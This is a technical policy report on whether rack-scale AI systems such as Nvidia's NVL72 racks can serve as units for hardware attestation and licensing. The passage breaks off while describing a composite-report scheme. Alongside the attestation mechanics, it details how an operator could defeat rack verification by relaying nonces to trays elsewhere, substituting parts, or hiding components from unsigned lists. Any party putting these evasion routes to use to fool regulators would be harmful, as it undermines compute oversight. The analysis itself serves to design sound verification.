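# Sealed rack-scale AI systems as a unit for attestation and licensing

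## What a rack-scale system is and what a unit of governance must do

A rack-scale AI system is a cabinet of accelerators, general-purpose processors, network switches, power supplies and cooling that a manufacturer designs and sells as one machine. Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and AMD's Helios each hold 72 GPUs, whereas a few years ago the usual machine was a server with eight. Governments and researchers who want to control AI through its hardware, by export rules, treaty or domestic law, need a unit to count, identify and license. The rack is now a candidate, along with the single chip and the whole data centre.

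Hardware is an attractive target for governance because it is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. States can restrict who buys advanced chips. Engineers can count the operations a chip performs, so regulators can use that number in a rule. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that computing hardware is physical, which makes it easier to place verifiable controls on it than on data or algorithms. They focus on agreements between states, where one side (the Prover) tries to show that it complies and the other (the Verifier) assesses the evidence.

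### From eight accelerators to 72

A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have to sit in the fast memory beside the accelerators. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which software can use roughly four-fifths. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the parameters alone need 13 H100s. Training needs 102 because it stores several more numbers for each parameter. Newer accelerators have more memory, and six of Nvidia's B200s, inside one server, would hold the same model. But models have also grown. Kimi K3, the largest that Xu and colleagues list, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would not fit on 31 B200s even if software could use all of their memory.

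A cluster of ordinary servers has plenty of memory in total, but the connections between servers are slow. When a group of accelerators shares a model, they often use tensor parallelism, in which each accelerator computes a slice of every large matrix multiplication and the group must combine the partial results in every layer before any member can continue. Many recent models also divide some layers into "experts" and send each piece of text to only a few of them, which produces frequent traffic among all the accelerators that hold experts. The accelerators cannot do other work while they wait for these exchanges, so a slow link slows the whole computation.

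A modern AI cluster has two networks. The scale-up network joins a set of accelerators, called a scale-up domain, with the fastest links, so that software can treat them as one machine. The slower scale-out network, usually Ethernet or InfiniBand, connects these domains into a cluster. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, put the difference in bandwidth at an order of magnitude. For years each domain was confined to a single server, and in many clusters it still is. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster with eight GPUs per domain, where any group of more than eight has to communicate over the slower network.

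Manufacturers responded by running the fast links out of the server and through the rack. According to Devraj and colleagues, domains have grown from 8 to 72 GPUs in the past five years while the bandwidth of each GPU tripled, and manufacturers' roadmaps now reach 1,152 GPUs. Inside the rack, the servers have become removable trays. Compute trays hold the accelerators and processors, and switch trays hold the chips that connect them. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 with 18 compute trays of four GPUs each, nine switch trays, and every GPU linked to every switch chip.

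Rack and domain are easy to confuse because they coincide in these products, but they don't have to. Xu and colleagues define scale-up without a fixed number of accelerators and allow it to extend over several racks, as it does in Huawei's CloudMatrix384. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes that system as a pool of accelerators, processors and memory on one shared fabric.

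Nvidia's description of the GB200 NVL72 as "one giant virtual GPU" is partly marketing. Devraj and colleagues recorded about 300,000 group exchanges during the training of four language models and found that identical GPUs doing identical work arrive at the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. The early ones wait for the last. In a domain of eight GPUs, this waiting can take up nearly 40% of the communication time in tensor parallelism, and faster links do not shorten it. For a domain of 72, the evidence is a model fitted to smaller systems, which predicts that the waiting grows with size. The sum of the 72 chips' peak ratings, the easiest figure for a regulator to write down, is therefore an upper limit on what the rack can do.

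### What attestation proves

In attestation, a device signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it runs, which someone elsewhere can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* sets out the general scheme. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet protocols.

At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret signing key into a protected component, the root of trust, or has the component generate its own, and then signs a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the device starts, unchangeable code measures the next piece of software before it runs, that piece measures the one after it, and so on up the stack. A measurement is normally a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.

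To check the device later, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The device signs this number together with its measurements and returns the result. The verifier checks the signature against the device's certificate and follows the chain of certificates up to a manufacturer's key that it already trusts. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so that no one can pass off an old response as new. Finally, it compares the measurements with a list of known-good fingerprints, called reference values.

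Data-centre equipment largely does this through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF, the industry association that develops the protocol, describes separate exchanges for certificates, challenges and measurements in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024). The specifications are now an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). Nvidia uses SPDM in its network adapters and runs the public service that supplies reference values for its products. The sample entries in the IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page, cover a GPU driver, GPU firmware, network-card firmware and switch firmware. Nvidia therefore makes the hardware, certifies the keys and decides which firmware counts as good.

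A valid answer proves that whatever holds the certified key signed those measurements after the verifier chose its number. But the measurements may date from the device's last restart, long before the signature, and the device's state can change a moment after signing. Anyone who extracts the key, or steals it at the factory, can sign whatever they like. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so owners may choose to trust only devices on their own premises. In governance, however, the party under examination keeps the hardware in its own building for years.

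A healthy device is not necessarily an authorized one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make, and so needs a list of particular devices. A regulator with a list of licensed accelerators is in the same position, and the signature alone does not show where an accelerator is, who is using it or for what.

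Attesting a rack requires evidence of its layout as well as its individual devices, because valid signatures from 72 genuine GPUs do not establish that the GPUs are in the same cabinet. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine made of separately attesting parts a composite device, and their example is a large router with many slots. Each slot produces its own evidence, and one main slot, the lead attester, collects it all, adds a statement about the layout of the whole and sends this to the verifier. A rack can work the same way, with trays in place of slots. The verifier also needs a rack inventory, a signed list of the devices that are supposed to be there, to detect missing or foreign ones.

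### Two kinds of licence and three kinds of seal

An export licence is a government's legal permission to ship or transfer controlled hardware. It applies before the hardware arrives and doesn't stop a diverted accelerator from running as well as a legal one. US controls sort chips into restricted classes by performance thresholds. Ansari points out that these controls depend on being able to check the end user after the sale, spot diversion through third countries and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, but don't provide the means to do so.

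An operating licence is a signed digital permission, usually with an expiry date, that hardware needs to run at full capacity, a requirement the hardware itself enforces. In one proposed design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks on the chip each check licences and keep a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Ansari says such on-chip metering still requires research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build and four more years to be in enough of the world's chips.

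People use "sealed" in at least three senses. In the commercial sense, a sealed rack arrives as one finished product. Nvidia says the GB200 NVL72 has more than 600,000 parts and over 5,000 copper cables and weighs one and a half tons, so few customers would assemble one from loose chips. Even so, Nvidia broke up the design so that partners and customers could configure and build their own versions. In the physical sense, a sealed rack has an enclosure that resists opening, or at least shows that someone has opened it. No rack on sale is known to have an enclosure strong enough for governance. In the cryptographic sense, a signed inventory ties the rack's parts together so that a verifier can detect a substitute.

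None of these implies the others. A cryptographic binding can expose a swapped tray but miss a probe clipped onto a cable. A broken physical seal shows that someone got inside, but not what they did. Ansari argues that tamper evidence, as in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, is the right standard against determined states because absolute tamper-proofing is unattainable.

### Five tests for a unit

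Whether chip, rack or something larger, a unit of governance has to do several jobs at once. Five questions cover them.

1. *Can inspectors count it?* The unit should be discrete, hard to hide and hard to count twice. A cabinet of one and a half tons does better here than a module that one person can carry.

2. *Can a verifier identify it?* A label on the door identifies a door. A unit passes when it can produce a fresh signature from a key that belongs to it alone, and a unit with many parts also needs an inventory.

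3. *Does it have a boundary that nobody can change unnoticed?* This covers the metal and the software. AMD, for instance, lets operators divide a Helios rack into isolated groups of trays, which it calls virtual pods, so part of the boundary of a scale-up domain is a setting that an administrator can change.

4. *Does it hold a meaningful and stable amount of compute?* Xu and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take at least 8,125 B200s, which would fill about 113 racks of 72. One rack is then a little under one per cent of a large training run of the previous generation: enough to be worth recording, though far too little to reveal the run. The amount must also stay the same from one unit to the next, or the count means little.

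5. *Can the owner repair and administer it at reasonable cost?* In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware. If a compute tray failed as often as one of those servers, a rack with 18 trays would have a hardware interruption about once a month. Many such interruptions end in an automatic restart, so the real rate of repairs is lower. Still, a seal that only a distant inspector may break would be an expensive thing to own.

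Keeping a rack's boundary sealed conflicts with repairing what is inside. According to AMD, technicians can remove any one of Helios's 24 trays without shutting down the rack, draining the coolant or disturbing the others. This makes upkeep easier, but it also means staff routinely open the boundary, so an outsider could distinguish a repair from a theft only with a record of each removal and replacement.

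Suppose a regulator took the cabinet itself as its unit and counted cabinets of Nvidia's GB200 family. Cabinets are easy to count, and the count needs little upkeep because it does not depend on which trays are inside. Identification is weak, because a serial number on the frame provides no attestation. The cabinet fails the boundary test because an operator could empty it without changing the count. It also fails the compute test. As Nvidia announced the product, one cabinet can hold a complete domain of 36 GPUs, a complete domain of 72, or half of a 72-GPU domain whose other half is in the next cabinet, so two sites with a hundred cabinets each could differ by a factor of two in computing power. Counting domains instead would settle whether two neighbouring cabinets are one machine or two, but an inspector could no longer do it by walking down the aisle, because the answer would depend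 on the cabling and on how the operator had configured the switches.

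## Nvidia GB200 and GB300 NVL72: what the rack contains and what it can attest

Nvidia has built two versions of its 72-GPU rack with Blackwell GPUs, the GB200 NVL72 and the later GB300 NVL72. They share a layout, and Nvidia has published enough about both to work out what an outside verifier could learn from each part of the rack.

### What is in the rack

The GPUs and CPUs sit in 18 compute trays. In the GB200 version, according to Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, each tray holds two "superchips", each of which combines two B200 GPUs with one Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor designed by Nvidia. Each tray therefore has four GPUs and two CPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs per rack. Although the rack is marketed as one giant GPU, each tray runs its own copy of the operating system, so an administrator has to manage 18 computers.

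Each GB200 tray also has four ConnectX-7 network adapters for traffic to other racks and two BlueField-3 units for storage and management. A BlueField-3 is a data processing unit, a network card with its own processors that can sit between the tray and the rest of the data centre and control the traffic between them. According to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*, a GB300 tray has four of the newer ConnectX-8 adapters and one BlueField-3.

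Nine switch trays, each holding two NVSwitch chips, connect the GPUs to one another. Every GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip in the rack. The links use NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU-to-GPU connection, and run through cable cartridges at the back of the rack. Trays plug into the cartridges with blind-mate connectors, which line up automatically as the tray slides in, so a technician can swap a tray without touching the NVLink wiring. The network ports are all at the front.

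The rack has eight power shelves, each with six 5.5-kilowatt supplies. Together they are rated at 264 kilowatts. A full GB300 rack needs up to 142 kilowatts, so by rated capacity five shelves could carry the load. In the GB200 rack, liquid cools the GPUs and CPUs, and air cools most of the rest. The GB300 rack also has leak detectors in the trays and in the rack itself.

Nvidia sells the rack under its DGX name, and other manufacturers sell it too. Supermicro's marketing page *Secure AI*, for example, covers the GB300 NVL72. In the DGX SuperPOD, Nvidia's design for a cluster of these racks, the customer owns and manages the hardware, sometimes in a third party's building. A signed inventory of a rack's parts would therefore have to come from the company that assembled the rack, which may not be Nvidia, and staff from several companies could have legitimate reasons to open it afterwards.

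Trays are the natural unit of repair, and the rack can run indefinitely with one missing. According to its release notes, version 580 of Nvidia's data-centre driver added support for running the NVLink network with one switch tray failed or removed. Each GPU then loses two of its 18 links, or a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth.

### Attesting a switch tray

Besides its two NVSwitch chips, a switch tray has a CPU on a plug-in module, which runs a Linux-based operating system called NVOS. It also has a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with circuits that firmware can reconfigure, and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer for remote administration. Version 5.0 of Nvidia's attestation documentation, from March 2026, describes how the GB200 switch tray attests.

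The BMC, the FPGA, the CPU's startup firmware and both NVSwitch chips each have a dedicated root of trust. Each of these parts keeps its firmware in two flash memories. The root of trust measures both, so an attacker can't leave a clean copy in one for inspection and start the part from a tampered copy in the other. It also measures the two flash regions that hold its own firmware.

The verifier does not communicate with the roots of trust directly. The BMC collects their measurements inside the tray over SPDM, and the verifier contacts the BMC through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. The exchange goes like this:

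1. The verifier logs in to the Redfish server on the BMC's dedicated Ethernet port and requests a list of the components that can attest. It receives five names.
2. For each name it downloads a certificate chain from slot 0, the slot that holds Nvidia's certificates.
3. It sends a request for signed measurements with three values: a fresh random number (a nonce), the slot number, and a code that stands for "all measurements".
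4. The BMC starts a task and passes the request to the root of trust, which returns its measurements as SHA-384 hashes, signed with an ECDSA key on the P-384 curve. The verifier checks the task's status until it finishes, then downloads the result.
5. The verifier checks the result in the usual way, against Nvidia's certificate authority and Nvidia's reference values.

An administrator can get the same reports through Nvidia's own command interface, but there the nonce is optional, and the BMC generates one if none is supplied. An outsider can't tell how old such a report is, so a regulator would have to insist on choosing the nonce.

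Redfish also requires a login, and the operator controls the accounts. A regulator would need credentials from the operator, or would have to send its nonces to the operator and wait for the answers. The operator could not forge the signatures in those answers, because neither it nor the BMC holds the private keys. But the signatures cover only the measurements. The list of five components in step 1 is an ordinary web response, so an operator with control of the BMC could remove components from it.

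Nvidia supplies one set of reference values for both NVSwitch chips in a tray because it expects them to run the same firmware. An untampered tray can still fail the comparison briefly during an update, when one chip has the new firmware and the other does not.

A separate report covers how the tray's CPU started up. The CPU is attached to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that accumulates measurements in numbered registers during startup. On request, the TPM signs the contents of chosen registers together with a nonce to produce a quote. The BMC can't supply the quote, so the verifier has to get it through NVOS, which uses a different pair of network ports and a separate login.

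In the previous version of its documentation, Nvidia (2025) published reference values for only two of the registers in the quote, register 0 (core firmware) and register 7 (Secure Boot policy). Register 4, which records the boot loaders (the programs that load the operating system), has no reference value. A verifier can therefore check the tray's rules for accepting boot loaders, but has no official value to compare with the record of those that ran. It could record register 4 on the day of installation and look for changes, though every legitimate update would then need an explanation.

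### Nvidia's certificate authority

All of these checks ultimately rely on trust in Nvidia. In the four-level chain that Nvidia (2026) describes for the TPM's signing key, a root authority certifies an intermediate authority for TPM identities, which certifies an authority at each manufacturing facility, which certifies the key in the individual tray. The factory link is a weak point for governance because whoever controls a factory's signing key could certify a key that exists only in software, and anything signed with that key would pass verification.

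Nvidia publishes its certificates at a public address. Besides the reference-value service, it runs one service that shows whether a certificate is still valid and another that compares a device's evidence with the reference values and returns a signed pass or fail, according to its product terms for confidential computing. Commercial use of confidential computing requires a paid licence. A regulator could do the switch-tray comparison itself, because the raw signed measurements are available, but it would still have to rely on Nvidia's root certificate. In an agreement between rival states, at least one side would therefore depend on a foreign manufacturer to say which chips are genuine. That may be tolerable for a US export rule, but China seems much less likely to accept it in a treaty.

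### Attesting a compute tray

Nvidia appears to have published no equivalent walkthrough for the whole compute tray, though the same documentation covers some of its parts individually. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 among the devices that attest through SPDM, so every network device described above can sign a report.

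A BlueField-3 generates its signing key during startup. Nvidia puts the first three certificates of the chain in the device's software image and writes a fourth into protected memory during production. At each start, the device's hardware root of trust and its most privileged code generate further certificates, which stay in volatile memory. The last certificate's key signs the measurements.

The BlueField-3 also has spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains. A regulator could perhaps use one by inspecting a tray and issuing its own certificate for the BlueField-3 inside, which would let it recognise the device at later checks. Nvidia describes the slots as being for customers, and no regulator is known to have tried this.

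The GPUs are harder to attest. According to Nvidia's 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, every Blackwell GPU has a private signing key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture and never exposes to software. But the published instructions, in Nvidia's *Attestation*, begin with creating a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer whose memory the CPU shields from the owner of the real computer it runs on. Nvidia's attestation service then checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's evidence about the virtual machine.

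Nvidia's Grace CPU doesn't support confidential virtual machines, which Arm provides for through its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia fixed the design of Grace before Arm had fully ratified CCA. The documented procedure for attesting the GPUs relies on a confidential virtual machine, so it doesn't work with the Grace CPUs beside them. Nvidia could offer another way to read the attestation report, since the key is inside each GPU and checking only firmware and identity doesn't logically require a confidential virtual machine.

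### Counting the reports

The published details are enough for a rough count of the signed reports that one rack could produce.

| Source of the report | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch trays: five roots of trust in each of nine | 45 | 45 |
| Switch trays: one TPM quote each | 9 | 9 |
| Compute trays: four ConnectX adapters in each of 18 | 72 | 72 |
| Compute trays: BlueField-3 units (two or one per tray) | 36 | 18 |
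| Subtotal | 162 | 144 |
| GPUs, if a verifier could reach them | 72 | 72 |
| Total | 234 | 216 |

The GB300 column assumes that its switch trays, which also hold two NVSwitch chips each, attest the same way as the GB200's. Both columns assume that every network adapter signs for itself. They leave out the compute trays' management controllers and CPU firmware, which may well have roots of trust too, so the real totals are probably higher. Nvidia's documentation does not list the power shelves or cable cartridges among the attesting devices, and copper cables have no signing keys.

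The 54 switch-tray reports expected from a GB200 rack don't show that the trays are in the same rack, even if every signature is valid, every nonce is correct, and every measurement with a reference value matches it. Each report covers one part's firmware and the verifier's nonce, with no information about neighbouring parts. The verifier reaches each tray over Ethernet, which works at any distance, so the nine trays could be in nine different buildings. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the operator can forward the verifier's request to a tray elsewhere and pass back the reply.

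The reports also do not show that the trays are wired together. The management ports are separate from the NVLink connectors at the back, so a switch tray on a workbench, with power and a couple of network cables, could return the same reports as one in a working rack. Software also partly determines the size of the machine, as with AMD's virtual pods. Nvidia's *Features* list for the GB200 NVL72 includes a default partition with all available GPUs and support for user-defined partitions. Splitting the 72 GPUs into smaller groups would not change any of the firmware that the switch trays measure.

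A verifier is more likely to overlook a missing part than a foreign one. If a switch tray is absent, the verifier gets 48 valid reports and no error message, and only someone who expected 54 would notice. The rack's only sign of trouble is lower bandwidth, since Nvidia's software keeps the network running without the tray. One tray could also supply the reports for two racks, and a verifier would catch this only by comparing the certificates from every rack it checks.

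A signed rack inventory, if updated after every repair, would catch all of these errors except those in the wiring. To catch wiring errors, a verifier would need evidence from the links themselves, such as a signed statement from each switch chip identifying the GPUs its cables connect to. Nvidia addresses how to bind the parts into one attested system in its next rack generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72. The reports also omit location, which Nvidia handles in a separate service, Fleet Intelligence.

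### From one protected GPU to eight

Confidential computing could also reveal something about the work a machine does. It runs a job inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and a verifier can use attestation to check the code loaded there. A developer might use this to prove that a training run stayed below some limit without revealing the model. For large models, the protected area has to include many GPUs, and published accounts of protection at that scale have fallen behind the products.

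In a taxonomy of April 2026, for example, Ansari wrote that current implementations on GPUs "do not yet support multi-GPU workloads" and concluded that the technique suits checks on a single GPU. The quoted claim came from an older source and was already out of date.

Nvidia's first version, for the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives), protected only one GPU per virtual machine. It reached general release in February 2024, according to the document history in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Data travels between the CPU and the GPU through a "bounce buffer", a region of memory that anyone on the machine can read but that holds only encrypted data.

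Nvidia then added a mode called Protected PCIe, named after the standard connection between a CPU and its GPUs. It places eight Hopper GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that join them inside one confidential virtual machine. Nvidia made the mode generally available for eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers with driver version 570 and extended attestation to the switches. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic among the GPUs over NVLink, because Nvidia removed that encryption to improve performance. Somebody with a probe on the NVLink connections could in principle read a model as the GPUs exchanged pieces of it. In release notes for driver 580.65.06, Nvidia (2025) limited the mode to eight-GPU, air-cooled Hopper servers and warned that users could get new encryption keys only by shutting down the virtual machine and starting it again.

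The Blackwell generation has encryption hardware in NVLink itself, but software support came later. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode in which one virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink traffic. The release notes from the same month still limited each virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU, a limit that Nvidia called temporary. In a forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and was promised the feature in a later release. A user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption.

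Nvidia's 2026 blog post supports the forum user's positive report, which would be weak evidence alone. Nvidia says that eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs, and it reports tests on a B300 server with driver 595.71.05. The test model, Qwen 3.5, has 397 billion parameters at one byte each, or about 397 gigabytes. A single B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the test must have used more than one GPU. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the texts and the number of simultaneous requests. Nvidia's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is better than the typical result.

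The correct limit on these products is therefore one eight-GPU server. Ansari's broader judgement, that confidential computing on accelerators still needs research before governments can rely on it, still holds. Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs in many servers, and large clusters depend heavily on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network adapters move data straight into and out of GPU memory. At least in the August 2025 software, confidential mode was incompatible with this feature.

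The threat model is a deeper problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks, such as a device inserted between the CPU and the GPU to record traffic, but exclude sophisticated ones. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but a regulator has to plan for an owner with a laboratory and possibly government support.

Attestation is also optional for the user. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone sets a flag that marks the GPU as ready. Nvidia's attestation software can set the flag after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand, according to the August 2025 release notes. The flag protects customers from accidentally running work on a suspect GPU, but a regulator cannot use it to make a customer run the check.

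### Does any of this cover a whole NVL72?

As of October 2026 the answer seems to be no, although some of the evidence points the other way.

Nertney and Mandakolathur require an Intel or AMD CPU with suitable protection, and the NVL72 has no CPU from either maker. Nvidia's *Release Notes* list the platforms that support its confidential-containers design, which are eight-GPU servers and a few smaller configurations with Intel or AMD CPUs. The list includes B200 and B300 machines with several GPUs in one virtual machine, but no NVL72. Every multi-GPU mode described above depends on a virtual machine, but Nvidia's *Support Matrix* marks the GB300 NVL72 "bare metal only", which means that the software runs directly on the hardware.

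Supermicro, however, advertises confidential computing, including support for confidential virtual machines, for the GB300 NVL72 and its eight-GPU B300 servers together. The claim is correct for the B300 servers, but for the rack it conflicts with Nvidia's own documents, which are more reliable than a sales page covering two products at once. In another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, someone asked whether the lack of support on Nvidia's small desktop system extended to the larger Grace-Blackwell chips, and the respondent wrote that it was specific to the desktop chip. That suggests the GB200 supports confidential computing, but the reply gives no driver version, number of GPUs or procedure.

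The most specific evidence is a hardware list from Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor. As of 21 October 2026, it lists both the GB200 NVL72 and the GB300 NVL72 as "expected", through a mode called Confidential Bare Metal. Judging by its name, this mode would protect a machine without using a virtual machine, which would suit a rack that Nvidia supports only on bare metal. "Expected" implies that customers could not yet use the mode on either rack.

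As of October 2026, a regulator could get more cryptographic evidence about running work from an eight-GPU B200 server than from an NVL72 rack. The server's GPUs and CPU can attest together, and a protected job can use all eight GPUs. In the rack, the documented attestation reports come from the switches and network devices, and there is still no published way to run one protected job across all 72 GPUs.

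## Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72: attesting the rack as one system

Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, replaces the Grace CPU, which kept confidential computing off the Blackwell racks, with a new CPU called Vera. Nvidia (2026) lists confidential computing as supported on Vera and unavailable on Grace. Nvidia also claims that the rack provides the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. If a regulator could use that environment, one check might cover 72 accelerators.

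### What Nvidia claims

The layout follows the Blackwell racks, with 18 compute trays of four GPUs and two CPUs each, and nine switch trays. Each switch tray holds four NVLink switch chips instead of two, so the rack has 36. Nvidia counts about 1,300 chips and 1.3 million components in the rack, which weighs about 4,000 pounds, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026).

In its technical overview of the platform, Nvidia describes a trusted environment that encrypts every path between the chips. Traffic between GPUs runs over NVLink, and traffic between CPUs and GPUs runs over NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip version of the same link. Network cards and other devices use the standard PCIe connection. There, the industry protocol Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the traffic, and a second industry protocol, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a protected environment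 check a device before admitting it.

Nvidia says that customers can verify the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values that Nvidia supplies. Nvidia can supply these values for its own firmware and drivers, but it can't know the right fingerprint for a customer's own program, so the customer has to supply that value. A regulator would therefore need to get the value from the company under examination, or inspect the program and compute the value itself.

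Customers can run the check through Nvidia's online service, reuse a cached result, or verify the evidence in a facility with no outside connection. The offline option might suit a government that doesn't want to send evidence about its data centres to an American company. But a local verifier may work from old data and miss a certificate that Nvidia has since revoked, as Nertney (2023) acknowledges in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nvidia's white paper on the first generation.

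Nvidia's overview doesn't explain how the switches fit into this environment. The NVLink 6 switch chips can add up numbers from different GPUs as the data passes through, which Nvidia says cuts the traffic of some group exchanges by up to half. In practice, a switch can't add numbers it can't read. Either the switches decrypt the traffic, so they belong inside the trusted environment and need attesting as much as the GPUs do, or protected jobs can't use the feature. The switches aren't on the list of parts that customers can verify.

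It is also unclear how the trays become one environment. If each tray runs its own operating system, as in the Blackwell racks, the rack is 18 computers and needs something to join their protected areas into one. Two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), covered this in a conference talk on 23 June. Their abstract mentions a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing and calls it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches as a unified system. This is more cautious than the January overview.

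### What had shipped by late 2026

Customers have the Vera Rubin NVL72. In June, Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that manufacturers were building systems for delivery in the fall. In July, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) described a Vera Rubin NVL72 running OpenAI workloads in Nvidia's laboratory. DataCenterNews reported Nvidia's statement that Google Cloud's first system based on the rack was running for Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup with early access. By November, Nvidia called the rack "now in full production" on its product page and said that server makers were shipping systems.

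There is much less evidence that customers can use the rack-wide trusted environment. In November Nvidia stated that its Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper platforms support confidential computing, but this refers to chip generations, not this rack in particular. On 21 October Super Protocol still listed the Vera Rubin NVL72 as "expected", like the two Blackwell racks. An April 2026 version of Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, a list for confidential containers, stopped at Blackwell, but the rack had not yet shipped, so the omission means little. No customer is known to have published an attestation result for a whole Vera Rubin rack.

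Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic between devices, whereas attestation establishes which devices are at the two ends, so a rack could have encryption without attestation. Press coverage has tended to treat encryption as sufficient. VentureBeat, for example, wrote that the rack becomes a "cryptographically attested" asset by encrypting every bus. According to the same article, the benefits depend on whether the attestation claims hold up in production. It also cites a survey in which 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestation. The survey covers confidential computing in general, so it isn't evidence against Nvidia in particular, but most of that experience must come from machines much simpler than a 72-GPU rack.

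### Relay and substitution

Nertney and Gilson wrote that the industry still has to work out how to bind separate components into one trusted subsystem, so that nobody can relay a report from elsewhere or substitute a part. They listed this with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy as industry-wide problems. They did not say that Vera Rubin lacks its own solution.

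These attacks differ from a replay, in which someone presents an old report and the verifier detects it by its wrong nonce. Nertney describes a second precaution against replays in Nvidia's online service for the Hopper generation. The server stores each nonce with the device's key for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses the same pair.

In a relay, the operator gets a new report by forwarding the nonce to a genuine device elsewhere, as it could with the Blackwell switch trays. In a substitution, the operator replaces a part with another, perhaps a genuine one of the same model, and the new part signs its own report. The signatures are valid in both cases because the device that signs is genuine, but the verifier is wrong about where that device is and what it is connected to.

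A cloud customer sends its model to a machine only after the attestation check succeeds. If an uncompromised GPU in another building answers the check, the model could end up on a compromised one. A regulator worries that one tray could answer the check for two racks.

Encrypted links could help show which chips are connected to each other. If two chips check each other's certificates, agree on a key that only they know, and encrypt all the data they exchange with it, each has good evidence of which chip is at the other end of the link. The signed reports alone don't provide that evidence. Someone outside the rack could use it only if each chip included the other's identity in its signed report. Nvidia's overview mentions the encryption but doesn't explain how the chips agree on keys or whether their reports identify the chips they are linked to.

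Nvidia already checks connections on a smaller scale, in Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode of its Hopper generation. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the verifier first counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is in the right mode. It then attests the GPUs, then the switches, and finally checks that the devices are connected in the expected configuration. Sample output in Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows this topology check on its own line, alongside the GPU and switch results.

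Nvidia's attestation tool is a precedent for attesting a machine as a whole, but it is designed for a user who has no reason to fake the result. According to Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide*, it needs a server with eight GPUs and four switches assigned to a single tenant. The tenant runs the tool and can load the evidence from a file instead of collecting it from the devices, so a regulator could not accept a "success" result shown on the screen of the company it is checking. The published steps also compare the machine with an expected pattern, not with a list of particular devices, so eight other genuine GPUs wired the same way should pass.

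Intel offers something similar for servers that combine its CPUs with Nvidia GPUs. One request covers up to eight GPUs and returns an overall verdict with details for each device. A 72-GPU rack would therefore take nine requests, and even if all nine succeeded, they wouldn't show that the groups of GPUs belong to the same rack.

### How a composite report could work

The following scheme illustrates how a verifier could attest a rack as one system. Nvidia's own design may differ. The scheme covers the 144 chips at the ends of the fast links (72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 36 switch chips) and leaves out network cards to keep the numbers simple. It assumes that every GPU connects to every switch chip, as in the Blackwell racks.

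Before the rack goes into service, the company that assembles it signs a rack inventory. The inventory lists the fingerprint of the device's public key for each position, and the positions the device should connect to. The verifier keeps a copy for later checks.

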